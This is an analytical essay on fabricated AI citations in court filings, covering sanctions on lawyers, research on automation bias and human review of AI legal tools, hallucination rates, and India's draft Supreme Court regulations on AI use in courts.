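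Courts have rewarded lawyers who find errors in their opponents' filings. In *Williams v. Honl*, the Oregon Court of Appeals ordered the lawyers who had filed a brief with AI errors to pay just over $8,000 to the opponents who found them. In *Support Community v. MPH International*, a federal court in California awarded fees to a plaintiff's lawyer who had reported defects in the other side's citations. According to Barago, the court also let the other side refile its motion without the fake cases but barred it from citing new authorities in their place.

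Lawyers who don't promptly report fakes in an opponent's filing can lose their claim to fees. In *Noland*, the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000, payable to the court, and awarded the opposing lawyers nothing because they had not reported the fakes and seemed to have learned of them from the court. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, two defendants pointed out non-existent cases. A third defendant's lawyer joined their objection only after the judge had demanded an explanation, and the judge refused that lawyer's request for fees.

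Other judges have only expressed disapproval. A Minneapolis court in *Nuvola v. Wright* called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked an opponent's cases, but declined to sanction him because he had not cited any fake ones himself. In *Dec v. Mullin*, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, wrote that the opposing lawyers' failure to catch the errors "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". At the New York hearing, Justice Hector LaSalle asked the other side's lawyer why nobody had raised the errors.

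ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports a harsher outcome in *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a dispute over shared custody of a dog. Leslie Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. Joan Pablo Torres Campos's lawyer did not notice and repeated them in a draft order, which the trial court adopted. Torres Campos appealed because the order relied on fake cases. The appeal judges agreed that this was an error but held that he had forfeited the argument because his own lawyer had put the cases in the order.

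That result is harsh on Torres, but his lawyer had presented the false cases to the court herself, so she had an ordinary duty to check them. The result gives weaker support for punishing a lawyer who only fails to notice fake cases cited by an opponent. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, told ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own submissions are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope".

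Another objection is cost. If one brief in ten contains a fake and a lawyer spends $600 checking each brief, the lawyer will spend $6,000 on average to find one fake. A court is likely to make the other side repay only the work on that brief, so the lawyer or the client has to pay for the nine checks that found nothing.

Supporters of expecting lawyers to check their opponents' citations reply that a competent lawyer should read the other side's cases anyway to answer them. The Minneapolis court took this view, treating a basic check of an opponent's citations as part of responding to their arguments. Checking is reasonable for the cases an argument depends on. But lawyers in the past often double-checked only citations that looked odd, according to Wilkinson, so a duty to open every case would add real work.

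It seems fair to refuse to pay lawyers for finding the other side's fake citations when they didn't find them, but fining them for missing the fakes would punish the wrong person. Even without fines, it makes sense to expect this checking only from lawyers, because a self-represented party without a commercial database can't be relied on to catch a law firm's fake citations for the court.

### When does skipping the check pay?

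A lawyer who thought only about money would compare the cost of checking with the likely cost of being caught. The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose an unchecked brief has a 10 percent chance of containing a fake, somebody finds half of all fakes, and the penalty is $5,000:

10% × 50% × $5,000 = $250

If a check takes two hours and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, the check costs $600. Skipping it saves $350 on average. The table shows the result when one assumption changes.

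| Chance of a fake | Chance of detection | Penalty | Average cost of skipping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | $5,000 | $250 |
| 10% | 50% | $12,000 | $600 |
| 10% | 100% | $5,000 | $500 |
| 2% | 50% | $5,000 | $50 |

If half of all fakes are found, the penalty has to exceed $12,000 before checking pays. Better detection helps, but even if every fake were found, the lawyer would still save $100 by skipping the check, so the penalty would also have to rise above $6,000.

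If improved models reduce the chance of a fake to 2 percent, as in the last row, a lawyer has even less financial reason to check, and the penalty would have to exceed $60,000 to make checking worthwhile. The fakes that remain would then be more likely to reach the court unchecked.

Real fines may be a weaker deterrent than the first calculation assumes. Vaquill found a dollar figure in only 158 (27 percent) of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, and the median was $3,000. If a lawyer caught with a fake had a 27 percent chance of paying $3,000, skipping the check would cost about $40 on average.

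Fines are only part of the cost, however. A court may order the lawyer to pay an opponent's fees, and clients may go elsewhere. Suppose a six-month suspension costs a lawyer $150,000 in lost work, and one in ten lawyers who are caught receives one:

10% × 50% × 10% × $150,000 = $750

The risk of suspension alone would then justify the check. In *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, Cao (2026) argues that sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to reputation keep lawyers checking. In Cao's model, people inspect work when the reliability of the inspection, multiplied by the stakes, exceeds its cost. The model is sensible, but Cao's evidence about lawyers consists of sanctions and court orders, which do not establish how many lawyers check.

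The calculation also depends on who pays for the two hours. A lawyer who bills by the hour can usually charge the client for them, but one who works for a fixed fee or a share of the winnings cannot. This may help explain why Pfefferkorn traced 56 percent of the lawyers' cases to the plaintiff's side, since American plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a share of the winnings. People who represent themselves risk only the court's penalties and the loss of their case.

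People don't seem to respond equally to the chance of detection and the size of the penalty, although doubling either has the same effect in this arithmetic. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of crime research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much more consistent evidence that people are deterred by the certainty of punishment than by its severity. Most of the evidence for certainty concerned the chance of getting caught. Lawyers who skip a check differ from people who commit crimes such as burglary, but they too may ignore a large penalty that they don't expect to face.

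Pfefferkorn suggested to Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention. Nagin's findings suggest improving detection instead, for example with automated checks when lawyers file. Courts can also improve detection by making lawyers reimburse opponents who find their fabrications. Those payments make a breach more expensive and give opponents a reason to look for one.

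## Does human review catch AI errors?

All of these rules depend on a reviewer noticing AI's mistakes. *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026), a report by Thomson Reuters, which sells Westlaw, presents hallucinations as a problem that lawyers and judges are well placed to solve with their usual checks on evidence. The company interviewed 17 people for the report, including nine judges and judicial officers, but interviews can't establish how many errors a reviewer will miss.

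The few experiments on legal work suggest that people catch most, but not all, errors when they can easily compare AI's output with its source. They are likely to do worse at noticing what the output left out.

### Why reviewers trust the machine

Psychologists studied automation bias long before generative AI existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes it to people overlooking signs of an error or thinking the machine's judgement is better than their own. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with suggestions labelled as AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when this took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

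Both conditions are common in legal work. Leaving a citation in a draft takes no effort, while checking it means finding and reading a judgment. Lawyers who choose to research with a chatbot probably also think well of it.

A more accurate tool can make human review less reliable, because when most checks find nothing, the reviewer has less reason to keep looking. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a theoretical paper on liability for AI, Bauer (2026) writes that the ability to oversee a system "decays precisely when the system is good", but assumes this rather than testing it.

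A survey of 380 Indian law students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) offers some evidence that people learn to check AI output by encountering its errors. Students who had come across several fabricated citations scored an average of 4.2 out of 5 for how much they verified AI output, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. The causation could partly run the other way, because students who check more will find more fakes. But if people learn to check mainly by encountering errors, fewer will learn to do so as models improve and make fewer of them.

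Fluent writing also removes a warning sign. LoDuca read the *Mata* filing for flow and large grammatical errors, but ChatGPT's writing rarely has problems with either. A reviewer has to open the sources to find out whether anyone did careful work. Cao argues that surface checks reveal less about this as models avoid obvious errors and format their citations properly.

Doctors are prone to automation bias too. In a crossover study, where the same people work both with and without AI, 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI's help, a figure Bauer traces to a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues. The percentage is a share of the clinicians' errors, not of all their diagnoses, and it doesn't count the mistakes that AI helped them avoid.

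### Trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised controlled trial of AI help with legal analysis. The researchers gave law students realistic tasks, let some use GPT-4 and graded the work without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster, but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

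*AI-Powered Lawyering*, a later trial led by Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning, compared work done with two newer AI tools to work done without AI. The tools were o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources first. The 127 students completed six assignments, and both tools substantially improved the quality of work on four of them, according to LawNext.

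AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that students' work had roughly the same rate of hallucinations with Vincent AI as with no AI, whereas o1-preview introduced new ones. The students could review o1-preview's output before handing in their work, so their review apparently did not remove all of its errors.

The most detailed evidence on review comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). A default judgment is a ruling that a claimant can win because the defendant never responds. The researchers studied debt cases in Los Angeles, where court staff must confirm that each claim meets certain requirements, such as having been filed within four years of the last payment.

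The researchers built an AI assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the evidence from the case file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly chose which students could use the assistant.

Averaged across requirements, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, and they took 26 percent less time. Each group did 204 reviews, and the files contained 89 failures to meet a requirement. The published rates imply that the students found 67 of these without AI and 75 with it. The assisted students still missed 14, or about one in six, despite having training, a checklist and quotations from the file.

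Worledge and colleagues also found that students rejected most of the assistant's incorrect recommendations but accepted some where students without AI had judged correctly. This is automation bias, although it lowered accuracy by less than the assistant's correct recommendations raised it.

Human review added little to the assistant's accuracy. On six of the seven requirements, students using the assistant scored one to three percentage points higher than the assistant alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the seventh, which compared the amount claimed with the original complaint, the assistant scored 93 percent alone and 91 percent with a student reviewing it.

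Courts also miss errors when they review files without AI. The Los Angeles court's attorneys have about four minutes to review each case file, which averages 55 pages. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court granted every one, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Evaluations of AI-assisted review should therefore compare it with the hurried review that courts already do, as well as with perfect review.

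Another worry is that people who rely on AI will understand the law less well and become worse at spotting AI's mistakes. Four University of Minnesota professors ran a 2026 trial with about 100 law students. Using AI in the early stages did not reduce the students' later understanding of the legal principles, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. The trial was too short to show how relying on AI for years affects lawyers.

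### Judges who use AI

In the study of New York's court rules, Williams cites a survey of federal judges. Of the 112 who responded, more than 60 percent used at least one AI tool in their work, and 30 percent used AI for legal research.

The largest experiment with judges took place in Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, gave trial judges access to JudgeGPT, a chatbot that combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a library of 129,235 Pakistani judgments and statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups:

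- 1,197 received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it.
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 received only the general course.

Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent. The appeal rate fell slightly, and the quality of the judges' writing did not appear to decline.

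These results are encouraging, but they don't show how many of JudgeGPT's errors the judges caught. A party may not appeal an error because they can't afford to or haven't noticed it. The quality comparisons may also miss errors, since an opinion can read well and still cite a false case. For these comparisons, the researchers had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the experiment, and two Pakistani lawyers who read the same pairs agreed with the model about 71 percent of the time.

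The judges in the trial decided an average of 115 cases a month, or more than five every working day, which left little time for checking. Judges who received the training asked JudgeGPT fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to verify, and used it more for tasks such as improving their own text. Teaching people which tasks to give to AI may do more good than telling them to be careful with all of its output.

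A judge who begins with an AI draft may also be influenced by anchoring, in which the first number or answer a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. Thomson Reuters describes a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and the framing of a question affected decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, lists similar findings, as well as studies of confirmation bias, which leads people to favour evidence for what they already believe.

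Those findings are about judges in general, so they only suggest how an AI draft might affect them. No published experiment appears to have given judges AI drafts with deliberate errors and counted how many they caught. Such an experiment would be a good test of rules like India's draft regulation 20, which requires judges to evaluate AI's advice independently.

### How often legal AI tools are wrong

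A Stanford test by Magesh and colleagues, first published in 2024, found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in commercial legal research tools. The test is too old to be a good guide to what the same companies sell now, and no comparable public test of the 2026 versions appears to exist.

The closest recent evidence comes from *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), which tested eight experimental systems that search a body of law before answering. Some questions were about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and others were about Luxembourg's civil code. The researchers split each answer into separate factual claims and checked whether the evidence supported each one.

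The best system overall, which used GPT-5, made at least one unsupported claim in 20 percent of its answers on the GDPR and 8 percent of those on the civil code. Systems that used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, did so in nearly half of their answers in the worst cases. An unsupported claim may be true, but a lawyer would still need to find support for it before relying on it. Stronger models than GPT-5 have since come out, so the best current systems may make fewer errors.

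Errors are also hard to find because a faulty answer often contains only one. GPT-5's answers on the GDPR contained about 18 claims on average, and half of the faulty answers had a single unsupported claim, which a reviewer can easily miss among the sound ones.

Das and colleagues found that questions containing a false assumption were especially likely to produce hallucinations. Questions written from a legal expert's perspective generally produced fewer hallucinations than questions written from an ordinary citizen's. This is a problem for self-represented parties, who are more likely to start with a mistaken idea of the law and less likely to notice when a chatbot's answer repeats it.

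Reviewers cannot rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to find its errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tested chatbots on Indian contract law and found that the rate of high-confidence errors was 31.7 percent for Meta AI, 15 percent for Perplexity and 6.7 percent for ChatGPT. Meta AI often applied rules that later amendments had replaced, yet its average confidence rating was 9.1 out of 10.

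Reviewers also have more to check than they used to. Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones. Courts had cited the typical case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, but the typical case from GPT-4o as few as 105 times. Even an experienced lawyer who might recognise a landmark case from memory has to look up an obscure one.

### Ben Green's objection

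The public policy scholar Ben Green argues that human oversight can do harm as well as fail to help. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm. His argument has three steps:

1. People usually can't provide the oversight that these policies expect of them.
2. The promise of oversight still makes a flawed tool seem safe, so governments adopt tools they should have rejected.
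3. When such a tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. Under this proposal, the public could review the justification before the agency adopts the algorithm.

India's draft ban on blaming errors on AI hallucination shows why the third step matters. Suppose a court buys an unreliable research tool and gives an overworked judge five minutes to check each list of precedents. If the judge misses a fake case, the judge is accountable for the decision, even though the people who chose the tool and set the workload could have done more to prevent the error.

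The best reply to Green is that checking a citation is much easier than judging a prediction. When an algorithm predicts that a defendant will miss a court date, the judge can't look up whether it is right, and if the judge keeps the defendant in custody, nobody will ever find out. But a reviewer can look up whether a cited case exists. Liu and colleagues quote a Canadian tribunal that said checking takes only "a simple search on CanLII", the country's free legal database.

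This reply defeats the first step of Green's argument for invented cases, provided that the reviewer has time and a good database. But a reviewer who has both may still not use them. Cao cites an examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference, that found fabricated citations in at least 50. Three to five expert reviewers had read each of those papers without detecting them. Reviewers of scientific papers don't normally open every reference, so they resemble a judge reading a brief more than a lawyer certifying one. Still, the finding shows that expert reading gives little protection against fake citations when nobody looks them up.

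### Summaries, reasoning and facts

The reply to Green is weaker for other kinds of AI output, such as summaries of depositions (testimony that witnesses give under oath before trial). Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype to help lawyers check such summaries. The nine transcripts they used averaged about 3,760 lines.

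In one example, a summary refers to a $10 million life insurance policy, but the cited testimony supports only the amount and doesn't specify life insurance. A reviewer can catch this error by checking the citation. But if the summary omits an important admission, there is no citation to check, and the reviewer has to find the omission by reading the transcript, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

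Using AI to direct people to the original text may work better. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting in the original document cut their time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

Omissions in legal reasoning are similarly hard to catch. Williams points out that nothing in a draft reveals that it has missed a controlling case, so the reviewer has to repeat the research to be sure. A New York judge has called failure to follow binding appeal court decisions a major problem in AI-generated filings. A lawyer could verify every citation in such a filing and still give the court a misleading account of the law.

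Human review can catch some errors in findings of fact but not others. A clerk with the case file could have discovered that Wingate's order named people who were not parties. But no document can confirm that a witness was telling the truth, so a judge who relies on AI's assessment of testimony can check it only against their own view of the evidence. Requiring human review is reasonable for the names of parties but offers little protection on credibility.

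### The evidence that review duties need

Williams argues that New York's review duties in effect require "appropriate reliance", which means accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers can measure this by how often people accept correct output and how often they reject incorrect output. Nobody has measured these rates for most legal tasks, so a lawyer can't know how much checking is enough.

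In Williams's view, legal institutions have filled this gap with procedures, such as training, checklists and approved tools. When the New York courts approve an AI tool for their staff, it means the tool is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular task. ABA Formal Opinion 512 lets lawyers check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. But a lawyer who tries a tool on a few short documents learns little about how it will handle a long case file.

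Williams contrasts this with technology-assisted review, software that finds the relevant documents among the many that parties exchange in a lawsuit. Courts have accepted it for more than a decade because people can measure how well it works:

recall = relevant documents selected ÷ all relevant documents

precision = relevant documents selected ÷ all documents selected

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 relevant documents, and the software selects 1,200, of which 900 are relevant. Its recall is 90 percent (900 of 1,000) and its precision is 75 percent (900 of 1,200). In practice nobody knows the true number of relevant documents, so lawyers estimate it from a sample they have labeled.

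This works because the collection is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and courts accept a certain error rate. Williams argues that generative AI lacks all three advantages. Each document it writes is different, checking one can take as long as writing it, and a single invented case is a serious failure even if the other citations are perfect.

The contrast is convincing for reasoning and summaries, but less so for citations. A brief contains a fixed list of citations, so researchers could test reviewers by adding false ones and counting how many the reviewers find. Liu and colleagues tested AI models in much this way. A lawyer who opens every cited case doesn't need to know the tool's error rate. Williams accepts that citation checking is a defined task with adequate tools, so the missing evidence is a poor excuse for citing a case that doesn't exist.

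### What a small miss rate does to zero tolerance

Even a good reviewer will let some errors through if there are enough citations to check. Suppose a brief has 30 citations, AI makes each one false 2 percent of the time, and the reviewer catches 90 percent of the false ones. These figures are invented for illustration. The chance that any one citation is false and gets past the reviewer is 2% × 10%, or 0.2 percent. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance that at least one remains in the brief is:

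1 − (1 − 0.002)^30 ≈ 5.8%

The table shows how this changes with the quality of the tool and the reviewer.

| Share of citations that are false | Share of false citations caught | Chance that a brief still contains one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 45% |
| 2% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 2% | 99% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 1.5% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 7.2% |

The last row shows what automation bias could do. The tool is four times as accurate as in the first three rows, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches only half of the false citations. More briefs end up with a false citation than with the less accurate tool and a careful reviewer.

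A second reviewer who also catches 90 percent of errors would reduce the risk from 5.8 to 0.6 percent, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. They may be related, because both reviewers could struggle with the same misleading quotation, or the second could skim because the first has already signed off.

If a court receives 10,000 briefs like the one in the example, about 580 will contain a false citation even though someone checked every brief. A zero-tolerance rule therefore can't guarantee filings free of false citations, but it can determine what happens when somebody finds one. If all the false citations were invented cases, a ruling with 30 citations like those in the example would have the same 5.8 percent chance of containing one that could overturn it under the Indian Supreme Court's "iota" rule.

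Whether it is fair to tolerate no errors depends on why the reviewer missed them. A strict rule is reasonable for invented cases, because someone who looks up every case in a complete database should find almost all the fakes, and one that gets through usually means that somebody skipped the check. It is less reasonable for misread precedents, because a reviewer can read the right case carefully and still misunderstand what it decided. The Supreme Court of India counted misread precedents against the customs official in Gadiya's case, a standard that even a conscientious official will sometimes fail to meet.

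## Can one rule bind every tier of a court system?

Justice P.S. Narasimha of India's Supreme Court helped decide *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the zero-tolerance ruling, which applied to every court in India at once. He also heads the committee that drafted the Court's AI regulations, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*. Outside the Supreme Court, those regulations would take effect only on the date each High Court's Chief Justice chose.

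The highest court in a system can tell every tier what the law is, but it usually can't hire staff for a trial court, pay for its databases or discipline the lawyers who appear there. A duty to check citations won't work without all three.

### Who runs which court

The Supreme Court's rulings bind every Indian court, but Article 145 of the constitution lets it make procedural rules only for itself, and only with the President's approval. Each of the 25 High Courts makes its own rules and supervises the trial courts in its territory. *Whether Draft AI Rules Apply To High Courts* (Dave, 2026) points out that no provision makes a High Court answerable to the Supreme Court for its administration.

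Tribunals are another separate case. In *Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a response from Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, Mishra, Narain and colleagues note that a tribunal's procedure comes from the statute that created it. The government generally controls its administration, while the local High Court supervises it.

Some officials who make legal decisions do not belong to a court, tribunal or statutory commission. One was the customs official who fined Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya ₹4.25 billion, so the draft would apparently not have covered that order. *Governing AI In Indian Courts* (Singla, 2026) reports that no central ministry has a policy on using AI in legal work, although the government is India's largest litigant.

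Courts also have unequal resources for following the same rule. Supreme Court judges have law clerks to look up authorities, but most district judges don't. The Indian government has set aside ₹535.7 million for AI and other new technology in the current phase of its court computerisation project, according to *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). India has roughly 20,000 district judges, so the whole sum would be about ₹27,000 (less than $300) per judge.

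Lack of money is not always a good excuse for failing to check a reference. Anyone with an internet connection can search the Supreme Court's judgments for free, and that search would have been enough in *Pooja Ramesh Singh*. But a judge with many cases to hear that day may not have time to look, and a reference to a private series of law reports can be harder to check.

### What the draft would set up

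The draft would create a permanent Apex Body at the Supreme Court. Six members would be judges, two from the Supreme Court and four from the High Courts. The others would include a civil servant from the technology ministry, experts in finance and cybersecurity, and at least one advocate. The Chief Justice of India would nominate nearly all of them. The body's main power would be to set "minimum mandatory standards" for AI use in every court.

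The Supreme Court and each High Court would also have an AI Committee of at least three judges, which would meet at least once every three months. The committee would approve AI tools, monitor compliance and issue local directions consistent with the national minimum. An AI Secretariat, headed by an officer of district judge rank, would do the daily work. An incident involving a High Court judge could put that officer in an awkward position, because High Courts control the careers of district judges.

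Several kinds of records would allow these bodies to follow what was happening:

- Every court would keep a register of its approved AI tools, with each tool's purpose, supplier, audits and incidents.
- Each court tool would have an audit at least once a year.
- Each Secretariat would keep a database of AI incidents and share its findings with the other High Courts and the Apex Body.
- Every High Court, tribunal and commission would publish an annual report on its tools, audits and incidents.

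The incident database would therefore be a network of up to 26 databases. The Supreme Court would not have to publish an annual report, although the Apex Body would publish one on AI in Indian courts. Public access to the registers would be subject to data protection, confidentiality and cybersecurity, which would give a court plenty of grounds for withholding its register.

A more serious weakness is that the audits must be "in-house", and courts are not allowed to give outsiders a tool's source code or data for an audit elsewhere. Yet two of the Apex Body's committees would develop and deploy AI tools, and Mishra and colleagues object that a body can't provide independent oversight of systems it builds. They propose outside auditors who sign confidentiality agreements. TaxGuru reports that an accountants' association in Surat has asked for something similar.

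Annual audits may also be too infrequent. Supreme Court Observer points out that companies often update commercial AI models without public notice. A newer model can invent more cases than an older one, as Liu and colleagues found with ChatGPT. If a supplier switched to a worse model the day after an audit, the change might go undetected for a year. The draft also calls for continuous monitoring but does not specify what staff should measure.

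### One fake case in a district court

Suppose the local High Court has brought the whole draft into force. A lawyer in a land dispute asks ChatGPT for a precedent and files the case it invents. The district judge relies on that case and rules for the lawyer's client. The losing side discovers a month later that the case is fake.

| Stage | What the draft provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
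| The lawyer files the case | The lawyer must declare the use of AI | The wording of the form, and who rejects a filing without one |
| Someone verifies the AI content | An AI Content Verification Authority oversees standards and tools | Whether it checks individual filings |
| The judge relies on the case | The judge is accountable for the ruling | Whether the judge must look up a lawyer's citation |
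| The losing side finds the fake | No specific procedure | Which office to tell |
| The Secretariat records the error | It must keep a database of AI incidents | Who reports an error made by a lawyer's own software |
| The losing side challenges the ruling | No special route, so it must appeal | Who pays for the appeal |
| The lawyer answers for the fake | The court can make any order it thinks fit | The penalty, and whether anyone tells the bar council |
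| The judge answers for the ruling | No disciplinary procedure | Whether the AI Committee should refer the matter to the judge's superiors |
| The public learns about it | The High Court publishes a yearly summary of incidents | Whether the summary covers what happened to the lawyer or judge |

The Verification Authority is the only body in this sequence that might catch the fake before the judge relied on it. Regulation 44 puts it in charge of "verification standards, tools and protocols" for AI-generated content. If it must clear every filing with such content, it could cause long delays, because India's district courts have more than 40 million pending cases. Lawyers often prepare urgent applications within hours, as Supreme Court Observer notes, and someone unlawfully detained can't wait for a backlog to clear.

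If the Authority only publishes standards, someone else will have to check the filing. The Authority might also concentrate on detecting whether AI wrote a document, which would not show whether the cases cited in it exist. The draft is also inconsistent about the Authority's structure. Its definition of generative AI refers to a "centralised mechanism", but regulation 44 directs each Appropriate Authority, a term that covers the Apex Body and every High Court's AI Committee, to set up its own.

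The fake might never enter the incident database, even though the draft defines an AI incident broadly enough to include harm caused by a lawyer's use of ChatGPT. The duty to report errors immediately applies only to a "Court AI Tool", and falls on the officer who supervises that tool. No such officer supervises a lawyer's chatbot, or one that a judge uses without approval.

The draft works much better if the invented case comes from an approved court research tool. The supervising officer must report it at once, and the Secretariat must act without delay and inform the AI Committee, which can order remedial measures. Other High Courts then receive the findings, so a court in Gujarat could stop using a tool because of a fault found in Kerala, without having to discover the fault itself.

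The losing side in the example could not use the draft's grievance procedure. Regulation 52 covers only harm from the uses of AI that regulation 20 prohibits, and a judge who trusts a lawyer's false precedent has not let AI decide the case. Regulation 52(2) lets a High Court set rules for grievances about any use of AI in court processes, but litigants in different states would then have different rights. The Surat accountants asked for a wider grievance procedure in the regulations themselves.

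The district judge would have no scale of penalties to follow. In *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations*, Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R criticise the draft's "undefined consequences and excessive discretion". One judge might warn the lawyer while another in the same building orders heavy costs. American courts already differ in this way. The draft does not mention the bar councils, the only bodies that can suspend the lawyer from practice.

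Singla gives the example of a client who drafts a legal notice with ChatGPT and doesn't tell the advocate, who then includes the notice in the pleadings. It would be unfair to punish the advocate for failing to declare AI use that the client had concealed. But the advocate could still look up any case cited in the notice, so the client's concealment would not excuse citing an invented one.

### How High Courts could end up with opposite rules

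Under regulation 1, each High Court's Chief Justice can set different start dates for different provisions. A Chief Justice could begin approving AI tools in January and postpone the incident database and annual reports indefinitely. Even the Apex Body's "mandatory" standards would not apply in a High Court until its Chief Justice brought the regulation that creates them into force.

A Chief Justice could also relax most of the rules after they took effect. Regulation 56 allows this for a particular court, AI system or set of circumstances if the Chief Justice records reasons. The prohibitions in regulation 20 and the draft's general principles would still apply. Those principles require periodic audits, for example, so a Chief Justice could probably make audits less frequent than yearly but not abolish them. The Apex Body must be told of a modification within two weeks, but it has no express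 power to reverse it.

High Courts have already chosen different policies. In April, the Punjab and Haryana High Court barred its judicial officers from using tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot to research the law or write judgments, according to *Supreme Court extends consultation on AI rules for courts* (2026), an opinion article in The Week by a Supreme Court advocate. Jagran reports that Kerala's High Court has made the tool Adalat AI compulsory for recording witness testimony across the state.

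Both policies could probably continue under the draft. Regulation 16 sets a presumption in favour of adopting AI, but a High Court can refuse a tool by giving reasonable grounds in writing. Punjab and Haryana has already raised concerns about invented cases and confidentiality. It could also approve no tools for legal research. Kerala could approve Adalat AI if a designated officer certified its transcripts.

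Gujarat's policy, also from April 2026, is harder to classify. LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* describes it as markedly cautious and concerned about over-reliance. Chambers and Partners' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* describes a court that has "leaned into efficiency" with tools for predicting its workload and directing cases to alternative dispute resolution. Both descriptions may be right, since a court can be cautious about using AI in judgments but enthusiastic about using it to manage cases.

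The rules for tribunals are more confusing. The Mumbai tribunal in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* is a bench of a national tribunal, so the Supreme Court's AI Committee would be responsible for it under regulation 33. But the bench sits in the Bombay High Court's territory, so that court's Chief Justice would apparently decide when it had to start complying. The same tribunal's Delhi bench could have to start on a different date. The definition of "Appropriate Authority" also refers to an AI Committee at the tribunal itself, but no other regulation creates one.

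### Does the Supreme Court have the power to do this?

The draft does not identify the law that authorises it. Dave argues that it is really legislation, because it creates permanent institutions, directs spending and decides who owns software. He cites *P. Ramachandra Rao* (2002), in which seven Supreme Court judges disapproved of the Court's own earlier time limits for criminal trials because setting them had amounted to making law. The Week reports that Chief Justice Surya Kant has said the Supreme Court is not a headmaster and must respect the High Courts' independence.

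The start dates partly answer this objection. If a High Court's Chief Justice brings the regulations into force, the High Court is arguably adopting them under its own powers. But the Apex Body could later revise its minimum standards, so the High Court would be agreeing to rules not yet written, and the draft has no procedure for withdrawing. Adoption by a High Court also does less to resolve the objection for tribunals, whose procedures come from their own statutes.

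Mishra and colleagues recommend a safer route, in which the Supreme Court would make binding rules for itself under Article 145 and publish model rules that High Courts and tribunals could adopt. The Court's e-Committee, which oversees court computerisation, has already published model rules for live-streaming hearings.

Live-streaming also suggests that that approach could spread AI rules unevenly. The Supreme Court approved live-streaming in *Swapnil Tripathi* in 2018, but Singla reports that several High Courts still do not permit it and that others offer it only to litigants in certain courts. High Courts would have less reason to reject a short rule about checking citations, however, because it would not require cameras or expose their hearings to the public.

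The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association, whose members file cases in the Supreme Court, wants such a rule. Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers* reports that the association asked the Court to drop the duty to disclose AI use, saying disclosure could prejudice litigants. Advocates would instead certify that they had personally verified every citation, using the certificate that already accompanies a special leave petition (a request for the Supreme Court to hear an appeal).

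This proposal is better than disclosure because it targets the mistake that causes the harm. But a special leave petition exists only in the Supreme Court, and a citation to a fake case may have passed through two or three lower courts before the petition is filed. High Courts would have to require the same certificate for filings in their own courts and in the district courts.

The association also asked that practising advocates have seats on the governing bodies and that AI be introduced gradually. It called the proposed structure excessively bureaucratic, with overlapping committees and approvals. Singla similarly complains that a company selling an AI tool might need 26 approvals, one from the Apex Body and one from each High Court. The draft offers faster approval for some administrative tools that resemble one already approved, but not for legal research tools.

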